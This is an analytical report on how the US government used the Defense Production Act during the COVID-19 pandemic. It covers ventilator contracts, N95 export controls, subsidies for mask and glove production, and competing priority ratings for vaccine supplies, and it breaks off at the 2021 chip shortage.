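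The cancellation reduced the loss. On the 12,300 machines HHS received, the overpayment was about $144 million by the staff's method, or $57 million at the Florida price. The House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2020) credited HHS with saving more than $400 million by ending the contract, but asked how much the department would pay Philips, Hamilton and Vyaire to settle the terminations.

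Trump had described the act as leverage over companies, but the staff found no sign that the White House used it to bargain with Philips. The company's first offer was $646,683,750, and HHS signed for exactly that amount. The administration also didn't use the act to get more machines under the cheaper 2014 contract. HHS could at least have cited the act's ban on higher prices for rated orders and asked Philips to justify the difference in price.

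HHS's inspector general audited the five largest ventilator contracts, worth about $2.4 billion, in *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements and HHS Policies*. The auditors found that HHS's preparedness office had not always monitored the contractors properly or reported contract data accurately. As a result, the office could not determine whether it had spent the money reasonably.

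## Masks: dividing a scarce supply and paying for more

GM had no existing ventilator customers when it accepted HHS's order, but makers of N95 respirators already had more buyers than they could supply. Before the pandemic, American factories met most of the country's demand for N95s. Bown (2022) reports in *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* that more than 95% of that demand was industrial, mainly to protect workers from dust and chemicals. In March 2020, the Food and Drug Administration allowed hospitals to use respirators approved for industrial work. This made much more of the existing output available to hospitals without using the DPA, but American factories made only about 46 million N95s that month.

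### 3M's foreign customers

On 2 April 2020, Trump signed a memorandum about 3M, the Minnesota company that made most of those respirators, which the White House published as *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company*. He directed Homeland Security, through FEMA, to use any authority under the act to acquire N95s from "any appropriate subsidiary or affiliate" of 3M. FEMA's administrator would decide how many. Like the GM memorandum, the 3M memorandum gave no price or delivery date, and it did not mention exports.

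Exports nevertheless became the subject of dispute. 3M (2020) said the next day that it would carry out the order, but disclosed that the administration had also asked it to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company objected that it was a critical supplier to health workers there. It also expected other countries to retaliate by holding back their own respirators, which would leave the United States with fewer than before. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called blocking the exports a mistake. He pointed out that Canada also sent medical supplies and workers to the United States, including nurses who crossed the bridge at Windsor, according to the Southeast Missourian.

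Retaliation was a realistic fear. France had requisitioned protective equipment on 3 March, Germany had banned exports of it a day later, and the European Union had imposed its own controls on 15 March. The United States also needed other governments' goodwill. That same week, China had allowed 3M to ship 10 million N95s from the company's factory there to American buyers.

A rated order gave the administration only indirect control over exports. It would have put FEMA ahead of 3M's Canadian customers, and if FEMA had ordered everything 3M could make, Canada would have received nothing. But 3M could still have exported whatever it made beyond FEMA's order. To ban exports outright, the government needed an allocation order, which FEMA did not issue until the following week.

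The two sides settled on 6 April. "So the 3M saga ends very happily," Trump said that day (Fortune, 2020). 3M (2020) announced that it would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its factory in China. That was 55.5 million a month, compared with the 35 million N95s a month it was making in the United States. 3M would also keep supplying Canada and Latin America from its American plants, and the administration agreed to help remove export and regulatory obstacles.

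By July, 3M had reported meeting the target, according to Bown, and officials told GAO that all or nearly all of the respirators had arrived by September. It is harder to establish how many would have come anyway. Bown compared exports of masks and respirators from each Chinese province in April to June 2020 with the same months of 2019. 3M has a respirator plant in Shanghai. Compared with the average province, Shanghai's shipments to the United States rose slightly more relative to its shipments elsewhere, and their price rose slightly less. Both results would be expected if the deal had redirected supply to American buyers. But 3M might have increased these imports without a deal, and other Chinese suppliers might have sent less to the United States because 3M was sending more.

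A priority rating had no legal force at 3M's Chinese factory, but because 3M was an American company, the administration could press it to redirect its subsidiary's output. The administration still needed China's consent. American trade policy had not helped, because the US Trade Representative waited until 17 March to exempt Chinese masks and respirators from tariffs, more than six weeks after a medical device trade group had asked for relief.

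By September 2021, HHS and FEMA had placed ratings on orders for more than 800 million N95s. The ratings helped some manufacturers obtain materials. One company told GAO that it had placed rated orders for meltblown fabric in the spring of 2020 to meet its delivery date. When competing rated orders exceeded the supply of fabric, HHS officials helped companies find other suppliers and other ways to make it.

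### Stopping exports at the port

Trump asked for an allocation order on 3 April, and FEMA's order took effect four days later. *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020) barred companies from exporting five kinds of protective equipment without FEMA's approval: N95s, other disposable respirators, reusable respirators and their filters, surgical masks, and medical gloves. FEMA skipped public comment, as the act allows in urgent circumstances. It published its general procedures for allocation orders on 13 May, five weeks after it began enforcing this one.

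Trump's instructions targeted brokers, distributors and other intermediaries who were diverting equipment overseas. In a statement the same day, summarised by the trade group AdvaMed (2020), he said manufacturers could still export when this was consistent with US policy and in the national interest.

Enforcement began with the electronic forms that exporters already filed with US Customs and Border Protection. Customs officers checked them for covered goods, and could also ask for documents or examine the cargo, according to CBP. If the rule applied and no exemption did, they held the shipment and notified FEMA. An interagency Export Cargo Review Working Group then reviewed it, as FEMA explained in a fact sheet. There were three possible outcomes:

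- FEMA could let all or part of the shipment leave.
- It could send the goods back for domestic use.
- It could issue a rated order and buy them.

FEMA's rule listed six considerations for this decision: domestic need, disruption to supply chains, possible hoarding or price gouging, the quantity and quality of the goods, humanitarian concerns, and diplomatic concerns. The rule did not rank them, so FEMA had wide discretion. It required a decision only within "a reasonable time", though FEMA (2020) told owners of detained goods to expect an answer within 72 hours.

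The power to buy a detained shipment came close to the requisition power that Congress removed from the act in 1953. FEMA had to pay, but the owner could not send the goods abroad while customs held them. Disobeying an ordinary rated order carries up to a year in prison under the act, but someone who knowingly evaded the export rule could face up to ten years under a separate smuggling law, which covers exports that breach federal regulations.

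Much of the export trade was exempt. The original rule generally let American manufacturers keep supplying foreign customers if they had held continuous export agreements since at least 1 January 2020 and had distributed at least 80% of their US output of the item domestically over the previous year. Customs also applied the rule only to shipments worth at least $2,500 and containing more than 10,000 items, according to an internal memorandum described by the law firm Nixon Peabody (2020).

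On 17 April, FEMA released ten more exemptions. The most important one was for goods bound for use in Canada or Mexico. FEMA reasoned that the three economies were so integrated that a shortage of protective equipment among Canadian or Mexican workers could interrupt American supply chains. 3M and Trudeau had made a similar argument two weeks earlier. For its first ten days, the rule had covered the same Canadian trade that the 3M settlement was supposed to protect, although 3M may have qualified for the manufacturers' exemption.

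Other exemptions covered donations by charities, diplomatic shipments, foreign goods passing through the country, and transfers from American companies to their own facilities abroad. FEMA argued that blocking donations would give strategic competitors a diplomatic opportunity. It also exempted sealed medical kits that officials could not take apart without damaging them. For five of the ten exemption categories, exporters had to certify the shipment's purpose in a letter. Customs could still hold goods if it suspected an exporter of rearranging shipments to exploit an exemption.

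With these exceptions, the rule mainly affected large commercial shipments by intermediaries to countries other than Canada and Mexico, roughly the trade Trump had set out to stop. It determined whether equipment could leave the country, but not which American hospital would get it. For supplies it controlled, FEMA used a software tool that combined states' requests with supply and health data, according to its *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021).

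### Extensions, and the rule's effect on trade

FEMA meant the rule to last four months but kept it in force for nearly 15. In August 2020, FEMA (2020) extended it to the end of the year and added surgical gowns to the list of covered supplies. A second extension, in the Federal Register's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce and Critical Health and Medical Resources* (2020), ran to 30 June 2021 and added syringes and needles to prepare for mass vaccination. By then the list covered only surgical N95s, which are made for medical use, rather than all N95s.

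FEMA justified each extension by citing requests from states and other governments that it could not fill. In August, it was short more than 6 million surgical N95s, according to a legal update on JD Supra. Between August and December, unfilled requests fell from 28 million to 13 million for surgical masks and from 11 million to 1.2 million for gowns. Unfilled requests for nitrile gloves rose from 139 million to 168 million. The United States made very few gloves, so restricting exports could do little about that shortage.

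FEMA did not say in its public notices how many shipments customs detained, or how many FEMA bought or sent back. The agency said in its 2021 assessment that it had used the act to keep medical exports for domestic use, but without those numbers it is impossible to tell whether this noticeably affected supply.

Trade statistics do not settle the question either. Bown found that American exports of respirators and masks to Canada and Mexico were 26% higher in the last three quarters of 2020 than in the same period of 2019. This increase does not show that the rule was harmless, because both countries, which bought most American exports of nearly all the covered products, were exempt after the first ten days. Exports of air-purifying respirators, which are more sophisticated than N95s and had a wider market, followed a different pattern. They surged in March, fell in April as the controls began,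 and recovered later in the year. Rising demand at home could have reduced these exports even without the rule.

The price of respirators and masks sold to Canada and Mexico peaked in April at 120% above its pre-pandemic level. By then, China's export prices for masks and respirators had risen by more than 700%. Bown asks whether the controls kept American prices down as a side effect. Another possible explanation is that large manufacturers chose not to raise prices. 3M said it had left its respirator prices unchanged.

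The dispute also gave Canada a reason to buy less from the United States. In August 2020, the governments of Canada and Ontario announced subsidies for a 3M plant that would make N95s in Ontario.

As supplies improved, FEMA made it easier to export a surplus. A company could submit a letter explaining, among other things, why its exports would not interfere with domestic demand, and FEMA aimed to reply within three business days. FEMA's *Information Update about the Export Allocation Rule on Medical Supplies and Equipment* (2021) confirmed that no restrictions remained after the rule expired on 30 June 2021.

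### Hoarding within the country

On 23 March 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13910, which gave HHS the power to designate medical supplies under the act's ban on hoarding. Two days later HHS listed 15 categories, including respirators, masks and gloves. It modified and extended the list in July.

HHS could issue the list quickly because it did not have to find a supplier, negotiate a price or arrange a delivery. The list changed what private buyers and sellers could legally do, but prosecutors still had to prove that someone had wilfully bought too much or stocked up to resell above the market price.

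Both tests are harder to apply in a severe shortage. A clinic that bought six months' supply of masks in March 2020 might have been hoarding or planning prudently. The resale test depends on the market price, which was rising fast. In April, Chinese masks and respirators cost about eight times as much to import as they had in December. A reseller could charge several times the old price and argue that this was the new market price. The law was easier to apply to someone charging far more than other sellers of the same product. 3M kept its own prices steady, which gave investigators a benchmark for judging resellers. It also said it was working with the US attorney general and those of every state to stop price gouging.

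Hoarding was one of the six factors FEMA considered at the port, so it could buy a suspected hoarder's shipment or send it back for domestic use without proving a crime. This port review did not cover goods kept in an American warehouse.

### Letting competitors coordinate

In August 2020, FEMA established a voluntary agreement for makers and distributors of medical supplies, which gave participants limited protection from antitrust law. GAO dates the agreement to 17 August, but FEMA dates it to 12 August in its own assessment. It was to last until 2025.

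By August, FEMA had been leading the pandemic response for five months, and companies had found a faster way to coordinate. On 4 April, the Justice Department used an expedited antitrust procedure to issue a letter supporting five medical distributors' work on Project Airbridge, a government programme that flew supplies into the country. Shipments arrived in about five days instead of the 30 to 45 they would have taken by sea. FEMA counted 249 flights carrying more than 1.7 billion items between 29 March and 30 June.

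FEMA set up five working groups under the voluntary agreement, and the one on protective equipment produced the most. On 8 December 2020, FEMA published a plan that allowed federal agencies to collect data from companies, use it to improve estimates of demand, and coordinate distribution. The group met until spring 2021 and sent its findings and recommendations to other agencies.

The groups on medical devices, diagnostic tests and drugs did not meet until the summer of 2021. They discussed what the country needed and, according to FEMA officials, found no problems that required them to keep meeting. The fifth group, on medical gases, focused on oxygen and planned to develop recommendations that autumn.

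These results are modest for an emergency power, and they included no additional equipment. The agreement was more useful as preparation. FEMA officials told GAO that it had given them channels to industry that they lacked when the pandemic began, including a list of contacts they could ask for information. They also expected to set up the next agreement faster. Companies joined voluntarily, so FEMA could learn only what they were willing to share.

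### Who paid for the extra N95s?

Export controls and ratings could only redistribute the respirators that factories were able to make. US output of N95s rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021, which exceeded estimated domestic demand.

According to GAO, four federally funded projects added over 50 million masks a month. That is a little more than a fifth of the 235 million monthly increase. Manufacturers' own investments account for most of the rest, up to about 185 million a month.

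3M began investing in mask production before it received any federal subsidy. It increased production in January 2020 and doubled its worldwide output to an annual rate of 1.1 billion masks. On 6 April it said that investments already under way would let it double capacity again within a year. It expected US output to rise from 35 million to 50 million masks a month by June. Five days later, the Defense Department announced the first federal awards for N95 production: $76 million for 3M, $29 million for O&M Halyard and $27.4 million for Honeywell. 3M received another $126 million in May and $37 million in November.

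The awards to these three companies totaled about $295 million. If that money paid for the four projects GAO counted, the government spent at most about $6 for each respirator added to monthly production. The awards cost less than the General Electric and Ford ventilators, and a respirator line can keep producing as long as someone buys its output.

Some of the private investment probably also depended on the government. Rated orders for more than 800 million N95s equalled almost three months of national output at the May 2021 rate, which must have made manufacturers more confident about expanding. GAO interviewed representatives of six companies that had received federal money to expand production of various medical supplies. Five said the money let them expand faster than they could have on their own, and three said they would not have invested without it. Recipients have a reason to praise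 a subsidy, and six companies are too few to represent the industry, but their answers suggest that some of the federally funded capacity would not otherwise have existed.

Bown concludes that, except for N95 production, federal investments in protective equipment probably did not improve supply until late 2020 at the earliest. The largest awards for gowns, worth $471 million in two rounds, came in September, seven months after HHS's secretary discussed shortages with Congress. Bown suggests that officials did not know which companies made protective equipment, how much they could produce, or what materials they would need to expand. The act's power to demand industrial data was designed to answer questions like these. *COVID-19 and Domestic PPE Production*, a Congressional Research Service report, also found that poor data and conflicting accounts made it hard to assess supply chains. It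 described the government's use of tools such as the DPA as selective and uneven.

### Most of the money came from outside Title III

The government barely used Title III to expand production of medical supplies. Between March 2020 and September 2021, the Defense Department reported investing about $3.1 billion in 60 projects to expand domestic production. Only six of them, worth about $200 million, used Title III. The April 2020 awards to 3M, O&M Halyard and Honeywell made up about two-thirds of that amount. The Defense Department managed the other 54 projects, worth $2.9 billion, under other authority, largely on behalf of HHS.

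GAO breaks down the 60 projects by type of supply:

| Supplies | Projects | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing materials | 30 | $1,773.4 million |
| Protective equipment | 18 | $957.5 million |
| Vaccine supplies | 3 | $230 million |
| Pharmaceuticals and other | 4 | $90.4 million |
| Materials for protective equipment and ventilators | 5 | $25.6 million |

The CARES Act, a relief law passed in March 2020, gave the Defense Department $1 billion for DPA purchases in response to the pandemic, but the department spent only about $200 million of it on medical supplies. It put another $100 million into a loan programme run by another federal agency, and the remaining $700 million or so went to defense suppliers in financial difficulty. That may have protected military production, but it did not increase the supply of masks.

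HHS paid for most of the medical projects from other emergency appropriations. Companies could receive money for equipment and new production lines either way, so the choice of legal authority probably mattered less to them than the size and timing of the award. But Title III accounts for about 6% of the spending, so crediting the DPA with the whole $3.1 billion would greatly exaggerate its role.

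### Gloves, and mask makers after the shortage

Glove production was much harder to increase because American factories had made so few gloves before the pandemic. "You can't surge zero," said John Polowczyk, who led the government's supply chain task force. He said the factories had made about 500 million nitrile gloves a year, while the country came to use 1.8 billion a week. At that rate, a year's output would have lasted about two days.

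Federal agencies began their glove projects in May 2021, more than a year after the first N95 awards. By September they had started ten, covering gloves and raw materials. Bown lists awards worth about $425 million to six companies by the end of June. The largest, $123.1 million, went to Blue Star NBR to make nitrile butadiene rubber, the main raw material, which the new glove factories would otherwise have had to import.

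The agencies expected the ten projects to increase output by about 1.5 billion gloves a month by September 2024. At the rate Polowczyk described, a month's added output would meet about six days' demand, but it would still be a large increase for an industry that had made a third of that amount in a year. The figure was a forecast, however, and several projects involved building new factories. N95 makers could add production lines to an existing business while customers urgently needed respirators, whereas the glove companies would have to compete with established producers in Malaysia, the leading exporter, probably after emergency demand had passed.

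Mask makers were already complaining about foreign competition when the first glove awards were announced. The shortage had drawn new American companies into the business, but prices then fell. China's export price for masks and respirators peaked at more than nine times its December 2019 level, but a year later it was less than twice that level. In May 2021 the American Mask Manufacturer's Association, which represented 26 small businesses, wrote to President Biden accusing China of selling masks in the United States below cost. It warned that 54% of its members' production would shut down within 60 days, and nearly 85% within a year. These predictions came from companies seeking protection from imports, so they are weak evidence of how many closed, but they show how quickly the new producers came to doubt that they could survive without help.

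Late in 2020, the Trump administration began steps that could have withdrawn protective equipment from an international agreement on government procurement, so that federal agencies could favour American products. Biden reversed course in April 2021. Bown suggests his administration may have feared that trading partners would retaliate against other American exporters.

Tariffs would also have helped domestic mask makers, but at the expense of hospitals and other buyers. Bown argues that a direct subsidy is more efficient if the country needs more capacity than the market will support. The subsidy would have to continue between emergencies, when voters and officials have little reason to think about masks. In 2021 HHS planned to spend nearly $1.4 billion from the American Rescue Plan on expanding or sustaining production of gloves, gowns and respiratory protection. In March 2023 HHS told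 GAO that it would set up its own Title III programme that year, partly to keep factories producing critical medical supplies.

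## Vaccine inputs: what happens when priority orders compete

Rated orders for ventilators and masks had competed for meltblown fabric more or less by accident in the spring of 2020, but vaccine orders competed because of the government's strategy. Nobody knew which vaccine would work, so by the autumn of 2020 the government had contracted for at least 100 million doses of each of six candidates. By the end of the year, all six contracts had the same priority rating, DO, the lower of the two levels.

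### Six vaccines and one group of suppliers

Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of HHS and the Defense Department, managed the contracts. Vaccine production has two main stages. One plant makes the active ingredient, called the drug substance, often in bioreactors lined with disposable plastic bags. Another plant puts the finished product into glass vials, a step called "fill and finish". Companies normally wait for trial results before they invest in production. Warp Speed paid them to set up supply chains while the trials were running, so they all needed bags, filters, vials and factory time in the same months.

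Some vaccine makers also shared factories. Catalent, a contract manufacturer, filled vials in Indiana for both Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. Emergent BioSolutions, another contract manufacturer, made drug substance for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca.

Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, traces when each vaccine received its rating and what became of it:

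| Vaccine | Contract rated | US authorisation | Rating removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 8 September 2020 | 18 December 2020 | no |
| Novavax | 10 September 2020 | none by the end of 2021 | 4 June 2021 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 21 September 2020 | 27 February 2021 | no |
| AstraZeneca | 28 October 2020 | none by the end of 2021 | 4 June 2021 |
| Sanofi–GSK | during 2020 | none by the end of 2021 | 4 June 2021 |
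| Pfizer–BioNTech | 22 December 2020 | 11 December 2020 | no |

Agencies also placed 20 ratings directly on vaccine supplies such as syringes, vials and manufacturing equipment, according to GAO. The vaccine companies passed their own ratings down the supply chain, so a supplier of bags or filters could receive rated orders from several companies and their contract manufacturers.

### How a supplier chooses between equal ratings

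Suppose a company can make 100 bioreactor bags a month. For October, it has accepted a DO-rated order for 70 bags from vaccine maker A and an unrated order for 30 from a flu vaccine maker. Vaccine maker B then places a DO-rated order for 70 bags, also for October.

1. The company cannot make 140 bags in October, and it accepted A's order first, so it must refuse B's delivery date.
2. It must offer B the earliest date it can manage. Only A's order ranks ahead of B's, so the company gives B the 30 bags it had promised to the flu vaccine maker and finishes the other 40 by about 12 November.
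3. The flu vaccine maker gets its 30 bags around 21 November, three weeks late, provided no other rated order arrives in the meantime.
4. If B cannot wait until November, it can ask HHS for special priorities assistance.

A keeps its place because it ordered first, even if A is a year from finishing its trials and B is a week from authorisation. The supplier has no authority to take that into account.

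Officials' strongest tool is a directive, which overrides every other order the supplier holds, whatever its rating. But Bown points out that the supplier cannot pass a directive on to its own suppliers without express permission. The bag maker could therefore have to put B first without being able to get the plastic any sooner.

In practice, Warp Speed officials, many of them from the military, did much of the rationing through constant contact with suppliers. The chief executive of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, said in January 2021 that the company spoke almost daily with "colonels and majors", drug companies and their contract manufacturers about how to divide limited supplies. Officials listed the critical supplies common to all six vaccines, according to HSToday's summary of GAO's findings. They also sent planes to France, Germany and Belgium to collect specialised equipment that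 would have taken weeks to arrive by sea.

They had to do this without knowing which vaccines would succeed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided independently which to authorise, and by the end of 2021 it had authorised only three of the six. About 300 million doses of the two vaccines Emergent was making reportedly went to waste because they were contaminated or had expired. The bags and filters used to make those doses were unavailable to anyone else.

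These losses do not show that it was wrong to give all six vaccines priority ratings, since the government was deliberately backing several in case some failed. The case for treating them equally was weaker by the end of February 2021, when three had authorisation and American plants had supplied more than 100 million doses of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. The three vaccines without authorisation kept their ratings for another three months.

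### What manufacturers told GAO

Vaccine manufacturers told GAO that the ratings helped them maintain a steady flow of supplies, though they had an interest in supporting a rule that put their orders first. Even with the ratings, staff at one plant making COVID-19 vaccines told GAO they had waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that usually shipped within a week before the pandemic.

One COVID-19 vaccine manufacturer warned that the ratings might leave makers of other vital medicines, including flu vaccines, short of materials. GAO cites its earlier review, *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), for the warning. The manufacturer was describing a risk rather than an actual flu vaccine shortage, but its warning is more persuasive than the praise because the ratings favoured its own industry.

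Agencies found similar conflicts outside medicine. They discussed whether rating hospitals' orders for liquid oxygen would leave too little for water treatment plants and space launch sites. They also met several times about resin, which goes into both syringes and firehoses. Hurricanes and ice storms in Texas and Louisiana had severely limited resin production. HHS's DPA office wrote a template to help staff assess how a proposed rating might affect a supplier's other contracts.

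### Pfizer first refused a rating, then asked for one

Pfizer agreed in July 2020 to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion but refused to sign a rated contract. It would be paid only for doses it delivered after authorisation, and it planned to make them entirely in its own American plants. The contract did not let a federal official observe production in those plants, although the government could do so at other companies. Officials therefore knew less about Pfizer's suppliers and had less power to help when the company ran short of supplies.

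By the autumn Pfizer wanted a priority rating. Officials did not grant one because they feared its orders would compete with those of the other vaccine makers, according to FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*. In December Pfizer cut its production targets, largely because of raw material shortages. Bown suggests that the other companies' priority may have contributed to Pfizer's difficulties.

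The government then used a rating to negotiate for more doses. Marketplace's *How President Joe Biden could use the Defense Production Act* (2021) describes a deal under discussion that month in which Pfizer would supply more doses and the government would help it get inputs such as lipids, the fatty molecules that enclose the vaccine's genetic material. The contract of 22 December added 100 million doses, with an option for 400 million more, and gave Pfizer a DO rating for raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies.

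On 5 February 2021 the Biden administration extended the rating to filling pumps and filtration units. Pfizer needed the extension because companies cannot use an ordinary rating to buy production equipment. Later that month, at Pfizer's plant in Kalamazoo, Biden said the equipment had "already helped increase vaccine production", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Defense Production Act Speeds Up Vaccine Production* (2021).

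It is hard to tell how much the priority rating helped. By the end of February, Pfizer had supplied 48 million doses and Moderna, which had held a rating since September, had supplied 55 million. These similar totals do not show that Moderna's rating was useless, because Pfizer was a much larger company with its own factories, while Moderna had never sold a product. By the end of June, the two had supplied more than 360 million doses. Over the year, Pfizer also added a filling line in Michigan and began using a plant in Kansas, and both companies reported getting more vaccine from each batch.

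### Merck agrees to make a rival's vaccine

Johnson & Johnson lacked working factories. On 2 March 2021 the government invoked the DPA and committed $269 million to adapt plants belonging to Merck, a competitor whose own vaccine candidate had failed. A plant in Pennsylvania would fill vials, and another in North Carolina would make drug substance.

The Pennsylvania plant took seven months to come into use, and the North Carolina plant produced nothing in 2021. Drug substance was the more urgent need because Emergent's plant had to close for four months that spring over poor manufacturing practices. This left a single factory in the Netherlands making drug substance for filling plants in the United States and South Africa.

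Merck agreed to do the work, so the arrangement did not test whether the government could compel one drug company to make another's product. Even with money and a willing partner, refitting a vaccine plant took too long to help that spring. On 11 March Biden announced that every American adult would be eligible for vaccination by 1 May, and Pfizer and Moderna supplied most of the doses.

### Tepezza loses its place at Catalent

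Tepezza was the only drug the FDA had approved for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can cause double vision, bulging eyes and loss of sight. Its owner, Horizon Therapeutics, relied on Catalent to fill the vials and had contracts guaranteeing it production slots in December 2020.

On 17 December, Horizon Therapeutics (2020) announced that Catalent had cancelled those slots because Operation Warp Speed had ordered it, under the DPA, to prioritize vaccines. Horizon expected Tepezza to run short by the end of the month, and that day it stopped new patients from starting treatment. Horizon did not name the vaccine, but S&P Global later identified it as Moderna's. According to Bown, Catalent received the priority rating through flow-down from the vaccine company it was working for.

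Under section 707 of the act, Horizon Therapeutics could not recover damages from Catalent. In January, Horizon asked the FDA for permission to make larger batches so that it could fill more vials in each slot it still had. It announced on 30 March that the FDA had agreed, and shipments resumed in April. The larger batches ended the shortage while Catalent continued to work on vaccines.

Tepezza sales were $820 million in 2020, the drug's first year on the market. Horizon Therapeutics (2021) reported sales of $2.1 million for the first quarter of 2021, all of it from an accounting adjustment to the previous year's sales. In the second quarter, sales recovered to $453.3 million, and the company raised its forecast for the year to more than $1.55 billion. It had started work on adding a second manufacturer in early 2020, but did not expect to have one until the end of 2021.

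Patients could not make up the lost time so easily. About 2,000 people taking Tepezza may have had to go without it for more than four months, according to *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. One of them, Vicki Grant, had received six of eight planned doses. By the end of March her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways. Other patients were posting on Facebook about having surgery. Horizon Therapeutics told investors in its annual report that it had also delayed two clinical trials and a safety study that the FDA had required.

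Prioritizing Moderna's vaccine may well have been justified despite the disruption to Tepezza. In December 2020 the country was heading into its deadliest winter of the pandemic, and Horizon publicly supported the vaccine effort. But the rules for rated orders did not require Catalent to consider whether its other customers' patients had an alternative treatment. If anyone had checked beforehand, they would have found that Tepezza was the only treatment for its disease and was filled at a single plant.

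Nobody knows how many other contracts suppliers broke because of vaccine ratings. *Drug Shortages Prior to and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* provides indirect evidence. It compared 571 drugs that had reported supply problems between 2017 and 2021 with 7,296 similar products that had not. Supply disruptions rose in both groups when the pandemic began, then returned to their earlier level after May 2020. The first vaccine contracts received their ratings that September, so the study offers no sign that the ratings caused widespread drug shortages. However, it was not designed to measure the DPA's effect, and its averages could hide a few serious cases like Tepezza.

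### The Serum Institute's complaint

The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, was producing AstraZeneca's and Novavax's vaccines. It bought equipment and materials from American companies, but its orders had no rating. At a World Bank event in March 2021, its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, said that difficulty getting raw materials out of the United States would seriously limit supply.

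On 16 April, as India was entering a severe wave of infections, Poonawalla appealed to Biden on Twitter to "lift the embargo of raw material exports out of the U.S." WITA's *Indian vaccine maker asks US to ease export curbs* reproduces the message. Das (2021), reporting the complaint in the Indian press, quoted a stronger version, that the United States had banned exports of raw materials and that this was "as good as banning vaccines".

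The first American reply was sympathetic but vague, judging by the headline of *We understand India's needs, says the US government*, on the website of ABLE, an Indian biotechnology association. American and Indian officials began working together on supplies later that month, and the US government shipped inputs to the Serum Institute in April and May.

On 3 June the administration announced that it was removing the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, and it changed their contracts the next day. Suppliers to the three companies could then decide which orders to fill first. Jeffrey Zients, who coordinated the pandemic response, said the government was confident in its supply of authorised vaccines (White House, 2021). He did not mention India when he explained the decision, but Bown believes foreign complaints contributed to it.

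The change gave the Serum Institute only part of what it wanted. Its orders no longer had to wait behind orders from AstraZeneca's and Novavax's American plants, but Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson still had priority.

### Was it an export ban?

Suppliers with rated orders could sell to anyone, at home or abroad, once they had met those orders, so the ratings were not legally an export ban. The government did restrict exports of masks and some other medical supplies through FEMA's allocation order, but that order did not cover bioreactor bags or filters.

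Trade records are also evidence against the claim. According to FreightWaves, Bown and Chris Rogers, an analyst at S&P Global, found that American companies' shipments of vaccine supplies to the Serum Institute had been rising in the months before June 2021. ABEC, a Pennsylvania company that was supplying the institute with large bioreactors, said the DPA had had "little to no impact" on its business.

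The Serum Institute may still not have received everything it needed, even though shipments rose, because its needs were rising too. If rated orders take a supplier's whole output of a particular filter, a foreign customer gets none, just as it would under an export ban. Ratings could even hurt companies that held them. Novavax made its American doses in the United States and its doses for other countries abroad, and it could use its rating only for the American ones. Suppliers had to fill AstraZeneca's American orders before those from Novavax's foreign plants, which may be why Novavax welcomed losing its own rating.

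Supplies would have been short even without priority ratings. ABEC's usual wait for bioreactor bags was 16 to 18 weeks, but in May 2021 it said many customers were reporting waits of 10 to 12 months. Outsiders could not tell which delays came from the shortage and which from a rating. Bown and Bollyky (2021) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the contracts' opaque terms let critics assume the worst. Biden's publicity about helping Pfizer made this more likely. Even the suppliers were hard to identify, and Bown and Bollyky (2021) had to build a database to map them for *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*.

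For finished vaccines, however, the 2020 contracts gave the US government the first doses made in American plants. Bown argues that uncertainty about when they could export encouraged companies to expand in Europe. The European Union overtook the United States in cumulative production in May 2021, and India did so in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants about 1 billion. Other causes, including Emergent's failure, contributed to the gap, so it does not measure the effect of the contracts.

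### Too little money for inputs

Operation Warp Speed spent more than $18 billion on vaccines and another $1.5 billion on contract manufacturing. It spent $340 million on glass vials, but much less on the specialised inputs that ran short. Cytiva, a main supplier to many of the vaccine companies, received about $32 million in October 2020 to expand its output of products such as bioreactors, mixer bags and the nutrients that cells grow in. Meissner, which makes filters, received about $13 million in April 2021. Suppliers mostly paid for their own expansion. MilliporeSigma, for example, invested about $70 million to double its capacity by the end of 2021.

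Suppliers had reason to be cautious about expanding, because demand would fall once the pandemic ended. Bown suggests that the DPA further weakened their incentive to expand by stopping them from charging more for rated orders. But the rule only forbids charging rated customers more than others, so a supplier could still have raised its prices for everyone.

Foreign plants depended on the same suppliers, and American officials knew little about what those plants needed. In the spring of 2021 they began consulting European and Indian officials and sent some scarce inputs abroad. Some went to CureVac, a German company whose vaccine then failed its trials. Bown and Bollyky had proposed an international agreement to coordinate subsidies for vaccine makers and their suppliers, but governments did not pursue it.

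## The 2021 chip data request: what was asked, how firms replied and what it showed

In 2021, as car plants stood idle for lack of chips, the Commerce Department spent months trying to find out which chips were scarce and where they were going. Operation Warp Speed officials could list the critical supplies that their six vaccine makers shared, but the department had no such list for semiconductors, which come in hundreds or thousands of types.

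The shortage had several causes. Before 2020, chipmakers were already struggling to buy equipment for making older kinds of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. Electric cars and 5G were raising demand, and the pandemic raised it further. Factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and COVID-19 outbreaks then cut supply. By September 2021 the average wait between order and delivery was 21.7 weeks, the longest since the financial firm Susquehanna began tracking it in 2017, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). The consulting firm AlixPartners expected carmakers to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in sales.

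### Why the government did not rate orders for car chips

Officials considered priority ratings. Carmakers discussed the DPA with the White House, and two senators from opposing parties, Rubio and Coons, urged President Biden to use it. Their *Letter to President Joe Biden* cited the halted car plants and a Pentagon warning about the military's reliance on foreign chips.

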